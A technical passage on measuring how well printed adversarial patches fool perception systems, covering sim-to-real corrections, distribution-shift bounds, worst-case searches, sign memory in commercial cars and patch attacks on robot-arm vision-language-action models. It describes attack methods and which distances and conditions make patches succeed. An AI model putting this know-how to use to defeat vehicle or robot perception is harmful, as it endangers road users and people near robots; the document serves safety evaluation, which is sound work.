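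Physical and simulated success rates can also be hard to compare, even when both are available. Huang and colleagues report that their attack made a robot model carry out the attacker's task in 75.84% of simulated trials. With printed patches on a real robot, it succeeded in 5 of 15 trials in one setting. In a second setting, two patches succeeded in 19 of 50 and 17 of 50 trials. But the simulated trials covered several tasks, while in every real trial the attacker's task was to pick up a knife instead of a carrot. In the second setting, objects also covered part of the patch. The drop therefore reflects these differences as well as the sim-to-real gap.

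### Correcting simulated rates with a few printed trials

A developer can also use matched trials to estimate the simulation's average error and subtract that error from a much larger set of simulated results. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ordinary robot tasks, and the same calculation works for patches.

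Let $R$ be 1 if the attack succeeds in simulation and 0 if it fails, and let $Y$ be the same for the printed patch. With $N$ simulated trials and $n$ matched pairs, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - R_i)$$

The first term is the simulated rate, and the second is the average difference between print and simulation. If the simulated trials are separate from the matched pairs, an approximate 95% margin of error is

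$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_R^2}{N} + \frac{s_D^2}{n}}$$

where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the simulated outcomes and $s_D$ that of the paired differences.

Suppose a patch succeeds in 12% of 10,000 simulated approaches. In 100 matched approaches, it succeeds 15 times in print and 12 times in simulation, an average difference of 0.03. It succeeds only in print in 8 pairs and only in simulation in 5, so the standard deviation of the differences is 0.36. The corrected rate is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, with a margin of 0.07. Almost all of that margin comes from the 100 pairs.

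The result would be just as precise without any simulation, because 15 successes in 100 printed trials also give 15% plus or minus 7 points. The correction helps only if print and simulation agree closely on individual trials:

| Agreement between print and simulation | Both succeed | Only print | Only simulation | Neither | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared successes | 0 | 15 | 12 | 73 | 15% ± 10 |
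| Some shared successes | 7 | 8 | 5 | 80 | 15% ± 7 |
| Every simulated success also occurs in print | 12 | 3 | 0 | 85 | 15% ± 3 |

In all three cases, Yuan and Zhang's consistency would be 97%. Yet in the first case, adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise than the printed trials alone. In the last case, it improves precision as much as more than 300 additional printed trials would. When the printed and simulated success rates are similar, the correction improves precision if the correlation between the paired outcomes exceeds about 0.5.

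In practice, simulation has only modestly reduced the need for real trials. Badithela and colleagues report that it cut the number of real robot trials needed for similar bounds by 20 to 25%. At that rate, a developer who would otherwise need 200 real approaches would need 150 to 160. In one case they describe, the simulation was too inaccurate to help. To limit the loss in such cases, they offer a version of their method that reserves a quarter of the permitted error for a calculation from real trials alone.

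*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the same kind of correction with scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, again to evaluate robots. Yuan and Zhang also rebuild scenes this way, so a developer could combine the correction with splatting to evaluate patches. The gain would depend on pairwise agreement, which the consistency measure leaves out.

### Small rates and careful sampling

The simple margin of error can be too small when successes are rare. Suppose the best patch in the stop-sign test succeeds in 75 of 5,000 simulated approaches, and the printed patch gives the same result as the simulation in all 200 real approaches, including three successes. The paired differences are then all zero, and the formula gives 1.5% plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. But approaches in which only the printed patch succeeds may be too rare to have appeared among the 200 pairs.

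A safer calculation bounds the printed rate by the simulated rate plus the probability that only the printed patch succeeds. Badithela and colleagues suggest giving about 90% of the permitted error to the paired differences, since there are far fewer pairs than simulated trials. With that split, the upper bounds are about 1.5% for successes that occur only in print and 2.0% for the simulated rate, which add up to 3.5% at 95% confidence. The three successes in 200 real approaches give an upper bound of 3.8% without any simulation, so even perfect agreement in the pairs barely improves the bound and leaves it well above the 2% limit.

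Badithela and colleagues' own intervals don't rely on the normal approximation and remain valid for small samples. They require the conditions to be drawn independently from the distribution in the claim, and the real trials to be chosen at random from those conditions. A developer who tests printed patches only on dry afternoons can't use the results to correct simulations of rain. Likewise, a correction measured within 3 metres would miss the errors of 15 to 17 points that Yuan and Zhang found farther away in the rebuilt scene. Several trials at one site also provide less information than the same number at different sites.

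If the developer adjusts the renderer to match a set of photographs, they should measure its error on new ones. Reusing the same photographs would make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

The choice of patches to print can also bias the result. A correction measured on one patch may not apply to another, because a renderer can exaggerate the effect of some colours and understate that of others. An optimiser running in simulation tends to select designs whose strength the renderer exaggerates. If the developer prints only the designs that score best in simulation, the simulation may appear to overestimate attack strength overall, even if a low-scoring design would work well on a real sign. The developer should therefore also print some low-scoring designs, preferably from several attack methods, and report their results separately.

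## Measuring how far the claim depends on the assumed conditions

Even a simulation that perfectly reproduces the results from printed patches gives a success rate for only one mix of conditions. If vehicles encounter patches under a different mix, the rate changes even though the patch and the model stay the same. Developers can calculate much of this change from results they already have and bound the rest.

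### One decal, several success rates

Shrestha and colleagues' results for a roof decal show how large the effect can be. They sorted their near-overhead simulated views into four altitude bands and measured the decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 in each. The table combines those rates with the altitude mix in their images and with three invented flight patterns.

| Altitude | Success rate | Share in the study's images | Mostly low | Even | Mostly high |
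|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% | 29% | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% | 23% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% | 23% | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| **Average success** | | **26%** | **51%** | **24%** | **12%** |

The decal's expected success rate is about one in two for an operator who mostly flies low and about one in eight for an operator who mostly flies high. Even for the second operator, the 10% of flights in the lowest altitude band produce 58% of the successes. The decal's overall success rate on this model, 12.7%, is an average over views up to 70 degrees from vertical, so it is not an estimate of either operator's rate.

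Across all viewing angles, the lowest band's rate also had the widest confidence interval, because results differed most between the three test vehicles there, even though the band had the most test cases (680). A developer who is unsure how often drones fly low is therefore unsure of both that band's weight and its rate.

A similar calculation can change the meaning of a published figure for printed signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs and filmed them from the driving lane, between 45 and 4 metres away. They divided the approach into nine distance ranges and measured how often a detector found the sign in each. These are the results for the YOLO v2 detector and the RP2 attack:

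| Distance | Clean sign detected | Patched sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 71.2%. The unweighted average of the miss rates in the nine distance ranges gives the same figure, but that average is already 66.4% for the clean sign. Most of the reported success comes from distances at which the detector never finds even the clean sign. Within 10 metres, where it always finds the clean sign, it misses the patched one in about 15% of frames, with every metre weighted equally. Beyond 20 metres, it never finds the clean sign, so the attack success rate cannot be calculated there. Shrestha and colleagues mark such cells "undefined" rather than zero so that they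 are not mistaken for evidence of robustness.

### When the attacker prepared for the wrong conditions

The attacker may optimise a patch for conditions unlike those in deployment, which usually makes the patch weaker. If the evaluator instead tests the patch under conditions unlike those in deployment, the patch is unchanged but the measured rate will be too high or too low.

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised patches for 100 target labels over a limited range of rotations or sizes, then tested them over the full range. Patches optimised for more angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average. Fendley and colleagues suggest the peak is lower because each part of the pattern has to work at many angles, so it can't be ideal for any of them. Size mattered most, and success fell sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30%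 of the image. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did at large ones. Location made little difference, as patches optimised at random places worked almost anywhere in the image.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, extended this to patches rotated in three dimensions. The table gives the average attack success over the whole test range for the five target labels easiest to produce. The first column is for patches optimised at a single angle or distance, and the brackets show the other optimisation ranges.

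| Factor | Single value | Narrow range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the image plane | 8% | 49% (±45°) | 65% (±90°) | 81% (±180°) |
| Turn to the side | 34% | 43% (±20°) | 48% (±40°) | 52% (±60°) |
| Distance, in arbitrary units | 31% (7) | 53% (6 to 8) | 56% (5 to 9) | 67% (4 to 10) |

The 8% success rate is an average that counts every angle of a full circle equally. The same patches succeeded almost every time when upright. A car's camera doesn't spin, and a patch stuck upright on a sign stays nearly upright in the picture, so the near-100% rate is closer to the relevant figure for a safety case about cars.

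The averages for sideways turns also depend on the test range. Lennon and colleagues tested 180 degrees of viewing directions, but a flat patch seen from more than about 70 degrees to the side almost never worked, however they had optimised it. The same patches that average 52% in the last column would therefore average about 67% if a tester counted only views within 70 degrees of straight on.

Both studies pasted patches into photographs and attacked one older classifier, so their percentages are weak evidence about a current vehicle. But later work supports the general pattern. In Yuan and Zhang's rebuilt scenes, patches optimised only for changes in geometry, such as rotation, size and perspective, worked across viewing angles almost as well as patches optimised for every type of change. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and image compression rarely succeeded away from the original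 view.

Attackers can also choose their optimisation distribution more cleverly. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) describes a method that draws difficult conditions more often. It gives each combination $i$ of viewpoint and lighting the probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{J_i}}{\sum_k e^{J_k}}$$

where $J_i$ is the attack's current loss under that combination, which is high when the attack is doing badly. With losses of 1 and 3, the program would draw the harder of two conditions 88% of the time. A success rate counted from those draws would be too low, because they over-represent the conditions in which the patch fails.

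An attack that does poorly because the attacker assumed unrealistic conditions gives poor support to a safety case, because the next attacker can correct those assumptions. Wang and colleagues found that earlier stop-sign attacks had used a range of sign sizes that did not match what a camera sees on a real approach. When they corrected this and accounted for the vehicle's braking, the rate at which a simulated car ran the sign rose by around 70%.

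The same problem may affect the roof decal, which succeeded in only 4.0% of views at 40 to 50 degrees from vertical. Shrestha and colleagues had optimised it only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, and a decal optimised for slanted views might do much better at 40 degrees. Lennon and colleagues' results suggest that a flat pattern stops working somewhere beyond 60 degrees. An assessor should therefore ask which conditions the developer built its test patches for, and should want some built for the conditions in which the system looks safest.

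### Three limits on the damage from a wrong distribution

If the developer has a success rate for every condition, they can correct the evaluator's mismatch by reweighting those rates. Often, though, some conditions lack enough tests or the true frequencies are unknown. Three simple bounds can then limit the error for a fixed patch. Again, $\pi_c$ is the true share of condition $c$ and $p_c$ is the patch's success rate in it, while $q_c$ is the share the developer assumed. The estimated rate is $p_q = \sum_c q_c p_c$ and the true rate is $p_\pi = \sum_c \pi_c p_c$. The developer should start from an upper confidence limit on $p_q$ to include sampling error.

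**No condition is more than $G$ times as frequent as assumed.** The true rate is then at most $G$ times the estimate:

$$p_\pi = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c \;\le\; \sum_c G\, q_c\, p_c = G\, p_q$$

With $G = 5$, the true rate can be as high as 0.05 when the estimate is 0.01. Suppose the developer assumes a low sun in 4% of approaches, and the patch succeeds in a quarter of these and never otherwise, so the estimate is 0.01. If the sun is low in 20% of real approaches, the true rate is 0.05.

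*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies this idea outside AI, to systems that shut down nuclear reactors. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of event, which supports a failure rate of at most about 0.001 at 95% confidence. Only 6 of the tests, a share of 0.002, cover the rarest kind. If that kind's true share could be as high as 0.102, $G$ is 51 and the bound rises to 0.051, about what 59 passed tests would support. An exact calculation gives 0.040.

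A little extra testing makes the bound depend less on the assumed conditions. With 300 extra tests of the rarest event, which is 10% more testing, the bound rises by a factor of only 2.3 if any one kind of event turns out to be that much more common. With 300 extra tests of all five kinds, it doesn't rise. For patches, this means adding trials in conditions that are rare in the logs but might be more common elsewhere, such as fog.

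A developer who knows the rate in each condition can get a tighter limit by working out the worst mix that $G$ allows. If each altitude band in the mostly-high flight pattern can be up to twice as frequent as assumed, the worst mix puts 20% of flights in each of the three lower, more dangerous bands and the remaining 40% in the highest. The decal's average rate is then 20%, whereas doubling the estimate gives a limit of 24%.

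**The two distributions differ by a total variation distance of $v$.** This distance is the share of approaches that would have to move from one condition to another to turn the assumed mix into the true one:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert \pi_c - q_c \rvert, \qquad p_\pi \le p_q + v$$

At worst, the attack fails in every moved approach under the assumed conditions and succeeds under the new ones. If $v$ is 0.1, an estimated success rate of 0.01 means a true rate of at most 0.11. The true rate would be 0.11 if a patch always succeeded in fog and never in clear air, and fog occurred in 11% of approaches instead of the 1% the developer assumed.

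This bound is usually too loose for small rates. The stop-sign claim's limit is 2%, so with an estimate of 1%, a distance just over 0.01 would push the bound past the limit. It is tighter than the first bound when a condition was extremely rare in the assumed mix. If the assumed share was 0.01% and the true share is 1%, then $G$ is 100 and the first bound turns an estimate of 1% into 100%, which rules nothing out, while adding $v$ gives about 2%.

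Knowing the success rate by condition again tightens the bound. If the success rate lies between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ in every condition, the true rate is at most $p_q + v\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$. Going from the mostly-high to the mostly-low flight pattern moves 60% of the flights to a different band, so the simple bound is 72%. The refined bound is 51%, which equals the true average because all the moved flights go from the safest band to the most dangerous.

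**A share $e$ of deployment lies outside the tested range.** The tests provide no information about those approaches, so the developer has to assume that the attack always succeeds in them:

$$p_\pi \le (1-e)\, p_q + e$$

If $e$ is 0.02, an estimate of 0.001 becomes about 0.021. Almost all of this comes from the untested 2%, so further tests inside the range would barely lower it. The first bound doesn't apply here, because a condition with an assumed share of zero makes $G$ infinite. The second bound still applies, with $v$ equal to $e$ if the tested conditions keep their relative frequencies. If those frequencies may also be wrong by a factor of $G$, the limit is roughly $G\,p_q + e$.

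The decal study's printed test shows why the pessimism is reasonable. The test's upper bound of 13.3% covers altitudes from 19 to 63 metres, but the only successful attack came from below 19 metres. If a tenth of a fleet's flights went that low, and attacks on those flights were assumed always to succeed, the bound for the whole fleet would be 22%.

All three bounds depend on how finely the developer divides the conditions. Merging conditions into a broad category such as "daylight" can hide differences between the two distributions but never add any, so coarse categories can make $G$ and $v$ look smaller than they are. The limits also have to hold for combinations of factors. If low sun and wet roads are each twice as common as assumed, low sun on a wet road may be four times as common, or more if the two tend to occur together.

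### Searching for the worst conditions

An attacker who picks the place and time changes the distribution far more than a change of season or city would. In the earlier example, a patch succeeded in 15% of approaches in the hour before sunset and 0.5% of the others, for an average of 1.95%. That hour accounts for 10% of approaches. If the attacker displays the patch only then, it accounts for all of them, so $G$ is 10 and the bound is 19.5%. An attacker who picks one junction out of 1,000 could raise $G$ to 1,000, which would put the bound above 100% and make it useless. The developer then has to look for the worst conditions directly.

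A reasonable search goes as follows:

1. List the factors that the attacker can choose, with their limits, and leave the others at their natural frequencies.
2. Estimate the success rate on a coarse grid of the attacker's factors.
3. Start from several of the worst points and make small changes that increase the success rate.
4. Optimise a new patch for the worst conditions found, and search again with that patch.
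5. Measure the final success rate with fresh trials.

Step 3 works better with a gradual score, such as the model's confidence that it sees a stop sign, because a count of successes may be zero at every nearby point. Step 4 is easy to leave out, but it matters because an attacker who knows the conditions has no reason to use a patch made for every condition. In Lennon and colleagues' rotation tests, patches optimised only for the upright position had the lowest average success across rotations but succeeded almost every time when upright. Testing only patches made for every angle would have understated what an attacker can do at that one. Lennon and colleagues measured average performance and left the worst case to future work.

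The worst conditions are hard to guess. The roof decal worked best from close up, but in *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors, the detectors did worse as a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. *AdvSerial* attributes this to a distant person covering fewer pixels, which gives the detector a weaker signal even without the attack. The worst conditions for the same object can also differ between models. Yuan and Zhang tested two detectors on traffic signs in the same driving scenes, and the conditions that helped the attack differed between the two.

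A finite search can miss the worst point. Suppose a patch works only within a tenth of the range of each of four factors, such as distance, angle, sun height and sun direction. Those conditions make up one ten-thousandth of the space, so the probability that 1,000 random tests all miss them is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. About 30,000 tests would reduce that probability to 5%. With six such factors, reaching 5% would take a hundred times as many tests.

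To rule out a worse point between two tested ones, the developer needs to know how quickly the attack's success rate can change. If it could change by at most one percentage point per metre, tests every 2 metres would locate the worst distance's rate to within one point, apart from sampling error. Such a limit is hard to establish for a large vision model, and the sharp spikes that Bagley and colleagues saw at particular distances suggest that it may often not hold. Without a certificate or such a limit, the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. The safety case should call the result "the worst conditions found" and state how many conditions were tried.

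### What a sensitivity report contains

A sensitivity report lets an assessor replace the developer's assumptions about conditions without running new tests. It consists mainly of a table of success rates by condition, with the number of usable cases and an upper confidence limit in each cell. The table should mark any cell that has no usable cases. Factors that interact need a joint table. Lennon and colleagues found that in-plane rotation and sideways turns had nearly separate effects, so two separate tables would lose little information. In Yuan and Zhang's printed tests, however, viewing angle had a very different effect at less than a metre than at 1 to 3 metres, so angle and distance need a joint table.

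The report should then give the overall rate under several weightings, with a reason for each. For a car, the weights might be based on last year's fleet logs, the winter months only, the city where the developer plans to launch next, and the place where attacks were found to work best. Small random changes to the weights are less informative, because they tend to cancel out and make the result look stable.

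The most useful entry is the weighting at which the claim fails. If a dangerous condition has the rate $p_1$, the average over the remaining conditions is $p_0$, and the claimed limit is $b$, the claim fails once the dangerous condition's share exceeds

$$w^* = \frac{b - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

For the patch that works before sunset, $w^*$ is $(0.02 - 0.005)/(0.15 - 0.005)$, or 10.3%. The developer assumed 10%, so a few more evening trips would make the claim false.

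For the roof decal, the table gives the share of near-overhead flights below 30 metres at which various claims would fail, assuming the other flights are spread evenly over the three higher bands.

| Claimed limit on the decal's success | Share of flights below 30 m at which the claim fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | fails at any share |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 68.0% |
| 70% | never fails |

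The 2% claim fails whatever altitudes people fly at, because even the highest band has a rate of 3.6%. The 70% claim needs no assumption about altitude. The claims in between depend on the altitudes people fly at, which an operator can restrict by setting a minimum or check against flight logs. The permitted shares use the observed rates, so a real report should repeat the calculation with the upper confidence limits, which would make the shares smaller.

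An assessor can test the report by choosing a weighting that the developer did not include and recalculating the rate from the table. If the table is too coarse for that, or if the developer supplies only overall rates, the assessor can use the three bounds instead. The developer has to measure the whole table again for each new software release, because the release may fail in different conditions even if its average rate stays the same.

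## From perception errors to unsafe behaviour

A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres before a stop sign in about 2.2 seconds, during which a camera running at 20 frames per second captures about 45 frames. Whether the car can still stop in time depends on which frames the patch affects and what the rest of the system does with them, so a patch that fools the detector in 15 frames may be more dangerous than one that fools it in 30.

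Most systems pass detections to a tracker, which typically accepts an object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row, so brief gaps have no effect. Some cars also store a sign's position until they have driven past it. A map or another sensor can fill in what the camera missed, although radar can't read a speed limit. An error that ends before the car has to brake may do no harm.

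The same parts can also make an attack's effects worse. A memory that keeps real signs also keeps false ones. One wrong movement by a robot arm changes what its camera sees next, so a brief error can persist.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed patches on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), optimised each on two public detectors, and tested whether the attacks transferred to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one car did both), which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

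The researchers drove each combination three times, at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Without patches, every car displayed every sign.

The patch had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The often-quoted 100% applies to two of the six attacks on that stop-sign function, and the average across all six was 33.3%.

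Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The two successful ones were versions of RP2 and SIB, with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. FTE had a published rate of 89.8% and had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here.

The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% arises partly because the original papers mostly counted frames or short stretches of the approach, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole approaches.

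Three runs per combination are also very few. A patch that fails in all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% bound), and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. These exact binomial bounds can be calculated even when every run has the same result, although Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that the lack of variation prevents them from calculating statistical significance for a single combination. They also argue that a few more runs would probably not change the results. Three runs in nearly identical conditions are also little evidence of how a patch would perform on another road or a cloudy day.

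They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of five brands, and they tested one car model from each of four of them. Other car models from the same brands may use different cameras or software. The results also don't support a claim like the stop-sign one, which covers attackers with full access to the perception model.

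### Cars that remember signs

To explain the low success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars apparently store the sign with its position and delete the record only after passing that position.

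Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier, because a single detection as the car approaches can be enough to store the sign. However, it doesn't explain the results for stop signs. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks, while the car that two attacks defeated did remember stop signs. Something else must have protected the first car, and the patches must have kept the second from ever storing the sign.

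Wang, Xie and colleagues turn the idea into two formulas, one for the chance of hiding a sign ($H$) and one for the chance of inventing one ($A$):

$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the system can detect a clean sign, divided into $n$ equal ranges. In range $i$, the hiding attack works in a share $f_i$ of the frames, and the inventing attack in a share $g_i$. The car drives at speed $v$ and must detect a sign for a time $t$ to store it, so the distance $d$ contains $d/(vt)$ segments in which it could store a sign. The exponent divides these segments evenly among the ranges. Hiding has to succeed in every segment, so the formula multiplies its probabilities. Inventing has to succeed in only one, so the formula subtracts from 1 the probability that it fails in all of them.

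With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, the chance of hiding a sign is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and the chance of making a nonexistent one appear is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%. An ordinary per-frame success rate would be 50% for both.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formulas to printed patches they filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres. The table gives their results for hiding a stop sign. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors the attacker had not used.

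| Attack | Full access, per frame | Full access, with memory | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB can also make a car detect signs that aren't there. When the car has a memory, the chance of this is 87.6% with full access and 64.2% by transfer, although per frame SIB was better at hiding signs. A stronger patch adds little to the chance of a false sign once the car has a memory. One design feature raised RP2's average per-frame rate from below 70% to above 80%, but raised its rate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

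No single exponent reproduces the figures with memory, because they are averages over three speeds and 20 values of $t$ between 0.05 and 1 second. The calculation also averages neighbouring ranges when one segment spans several of them. FTE's 5.2% is therefore higher than its 3.1% success rate in the worst range.

The result depends heavily on $t$, which only the manufacturers know. The parked-car experiment shows only that one second is enough. If a hiding attack works in half the frames at every distance up to 30 metres and the car drives at 30 mph, the formula gives 21% for a $t$ of one second, 4.5% for half a second, and less than one in a million for a tenth of a second. A developer can look up $t$ in the system's design, so they should not average over guesses.

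Speed matters in the same way. A car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to store the sign as one at 30 mph, so the slow drives on the car park roof made the sign harder to hide. Some of the 28 combinations that had no effect might work at normal speed.

Neither formula covers a patch that makes one sign look like another. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the car displays the speed limit from its last reading before the sign; otherwise, it displays the one from its first reading, taken at the greatest distance.

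### When the segments are not independent

Multiplying the rates is valid only if success in one segment doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. But the segments of one approach may be correlated, as frames from one scene are. A patch that works on a cloudy day and fails in sunshine may succeed in every segment of one approach and in none of another. The table compares three patterns, all with a 50% success rate in each of five segments.

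| Relation between segments | Sign hidden throughout | False sign stored |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% chance that the next segment has the same result | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| All succeed or all fail | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the real chance of hiding the sign is 16 times what the formula gives. This ratio grows as the success rates get smaller, and low rates matter most for a safety claim. With a 10% success rate in each of five segments, the formula gives 0.001%, but if the segments succeed or fail together, the sign stays hidden in 10% of approaches.

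For inventing signs, independence gives a higher figure than positive correlation, so the formula is usually cautious.

The commercial tests suggest that a patch's results are correlated across segments. At 5 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to drive 25 metres. If it can store a sign within a second, it has at least 11 chances to do so. If a patch had an independent 46% chance of working in each segment, in line with SIB's published transfer rate, it would work in all 11 about once in 5,000 runs. SIB did so in three runs out of three against one car and never against the others. An average transfer rate of 46% may therefore combine systems on which a patch nearly always works with systems on which it nearly always fails, and raising that average to a power would not give the right success rate per run for either kind.

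The simplest solution is for the developer to run complete approaches and count those in which the system never stored the sign, rather than multiply the rates for each segment. If only the segment rates are available, the lowest rate of hiding the sign is an upper bound on the chance of hiding it throughout the approach, however the segments are correlated. For attacks that make the system detect a nonexistent sign, the upper bound is the sum of the segment rates for that error. Both bounds need rates for the segments that the system uses, not averages over arbitrary distance ranges.

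### Tracking and braking in simulation

Wang and colleagues (2023) filmed stop signs from the driving lane. To examine the steps between detection and braking, they fed the detection rates from this footage into a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. No patch caused the car to cross the stop line, even though one attack had a reported per-frame success rate of 71.2%.

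At 30 mph, the car's braking distance was about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector found a sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was still tracking the sign when the car reached its braking distance. Missing the sign at closer range would not have mattered, because the car was already stopping.

An attacker can use the same mechanism to choose which distances to target. The redesigned patches, which brought the increase of around 70 percentage points mentioned earlier, targeted the distances between the point where the detector first finds a clean sign and the point where the car must brake. With the three redesigned attacks, the car crossed the line in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the speed and the detector.

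The car's settings also changed the outcome for a given patch. When the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames, the original FTE patch made a car travelling at 35 mph cross the line in 50% of runs with braking at 3.4 m/s², but in none at 6.0 m/s². The redesigned patch succeeded in 90% of runs even at the higher braking rate. A developer who changes the tracker or the brakes therefore has to repeat the system test, even if the detector stays the same.

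The detectors are old now, and ten runs without a violation are weaker evidence than they look, because they are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. More importantly, Wang and colleagues simulated a 60% miss rate by dropping each detection at random with a probability of 60%, so any given six consecutive frames would all be misses only 4.7% of the time. If real misses come in long runs, a tracker that loses the sign after six consecutive misses will do so far more often. The simulation may therefore have made the car look safer than it was, for the same reason that the product formula can.

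### Printed patches and robot arms

OpenVLA, a widely studied open VLA, chooses each movement from the current image and the instruction, and has no tracker to compensate for a few bad frames. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used it to control a real arm with an overhead camera. They mounted a printed patch, 18 cm square, on a rigid support in the workspace and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. The intervals in the table are exact, two-sided and 95%, calculated from the reported rates.

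| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% (58 to 84%) | 12% (5 to 24%) | 60 ± 15 |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% (43 to 72%) | 8% (2 to 19%) | 50 ± 16 |

The drops are much too large to be chance if the trials were reasonably independent. In their simulations, Wang, Han and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all attempts that fail under attack. That definition would give 88% and 92% here, but the arm failed 28% and 42% of the time without any patch. The rates are about 83% and 86% if we count only tasks the arm could do without the patch, assuming that the patch never turned a failure into a success.

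The trial doesn't show how much of the drop came from the optimised pattern. Wang, Han and colleagues report no harmless printed control, so an unfamiliar board in view could have caused some of the failures, though the effect is large enough that the pattern was probably the main cause. They also kept the patch roughly facing the camera and report no results for other angles or lighting. The trial therefore can't establish a net attack success rate or a rate for varied conditions.

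The attacker in this study sees only the beginning of the robot's movement, by default the first 40 frames, and must then settle on a final patch. The attacker also needs access to the model's internals, including its attention maps, which show which parts of the image the model links to each word. In simulation, simple image processing only slightly reduced the average failure rate, from 81.0% without a defence to 79.2% with strong image compression and 80.2% with blur.

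Other trials with printed patches have been smaller or less destructive, and they measured a different outcome. The two redirection attacks described earlier succeeded in 8 of 15 and 5 of 15 trials, with 95% intervals of 27 to 79% and 12 to 62%. These counts leave out trials in which the patch only spoiled the task.

Some results labelled "physical" don't come from printed patches. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised patches on one version of OpenVLA and tested them on others. On one of these, average task success fell from 98.25% to 5.75% in the "simulated" columns and to 40.25% in the "physical" ones. "Physical" here appears to mean that the attacker used a model trained on recordings of real robots. Both sets of results use tasks from LIBERO, a robot simulator, and their success rates without a patch are identical. The 40.25% figure is useful evidence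 of transfer between models, but it does not measure the sim-to-real gap.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

Removing a patch restores the robot's clean image, but it doesn't put the arm or the objects back where they were. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in LIBERO. They let a digital patch disturb a version of OpenVLA for a set time, removed it, and checked whether the same model could still finish the task in the remaining steps. They counted time from when the patch began to change the robot's actions, in action chunks of eight movements that together last 0.4 seconds.

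Any disturbance takes up time, so a low recovery rate alone would not show that the optimised pattern caused the failures. Wu and colleagues therefore added three controls. One was a patch of the same size with random content. The other two used no patch but added errors to the robot's movements, as large as those the adversarial patch had caused. The direction of the error changed at random with every chunk in one and stayed constant in the other. The table shows the share of episodes on long tasks that the robot could still complete.

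| Chunks after the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
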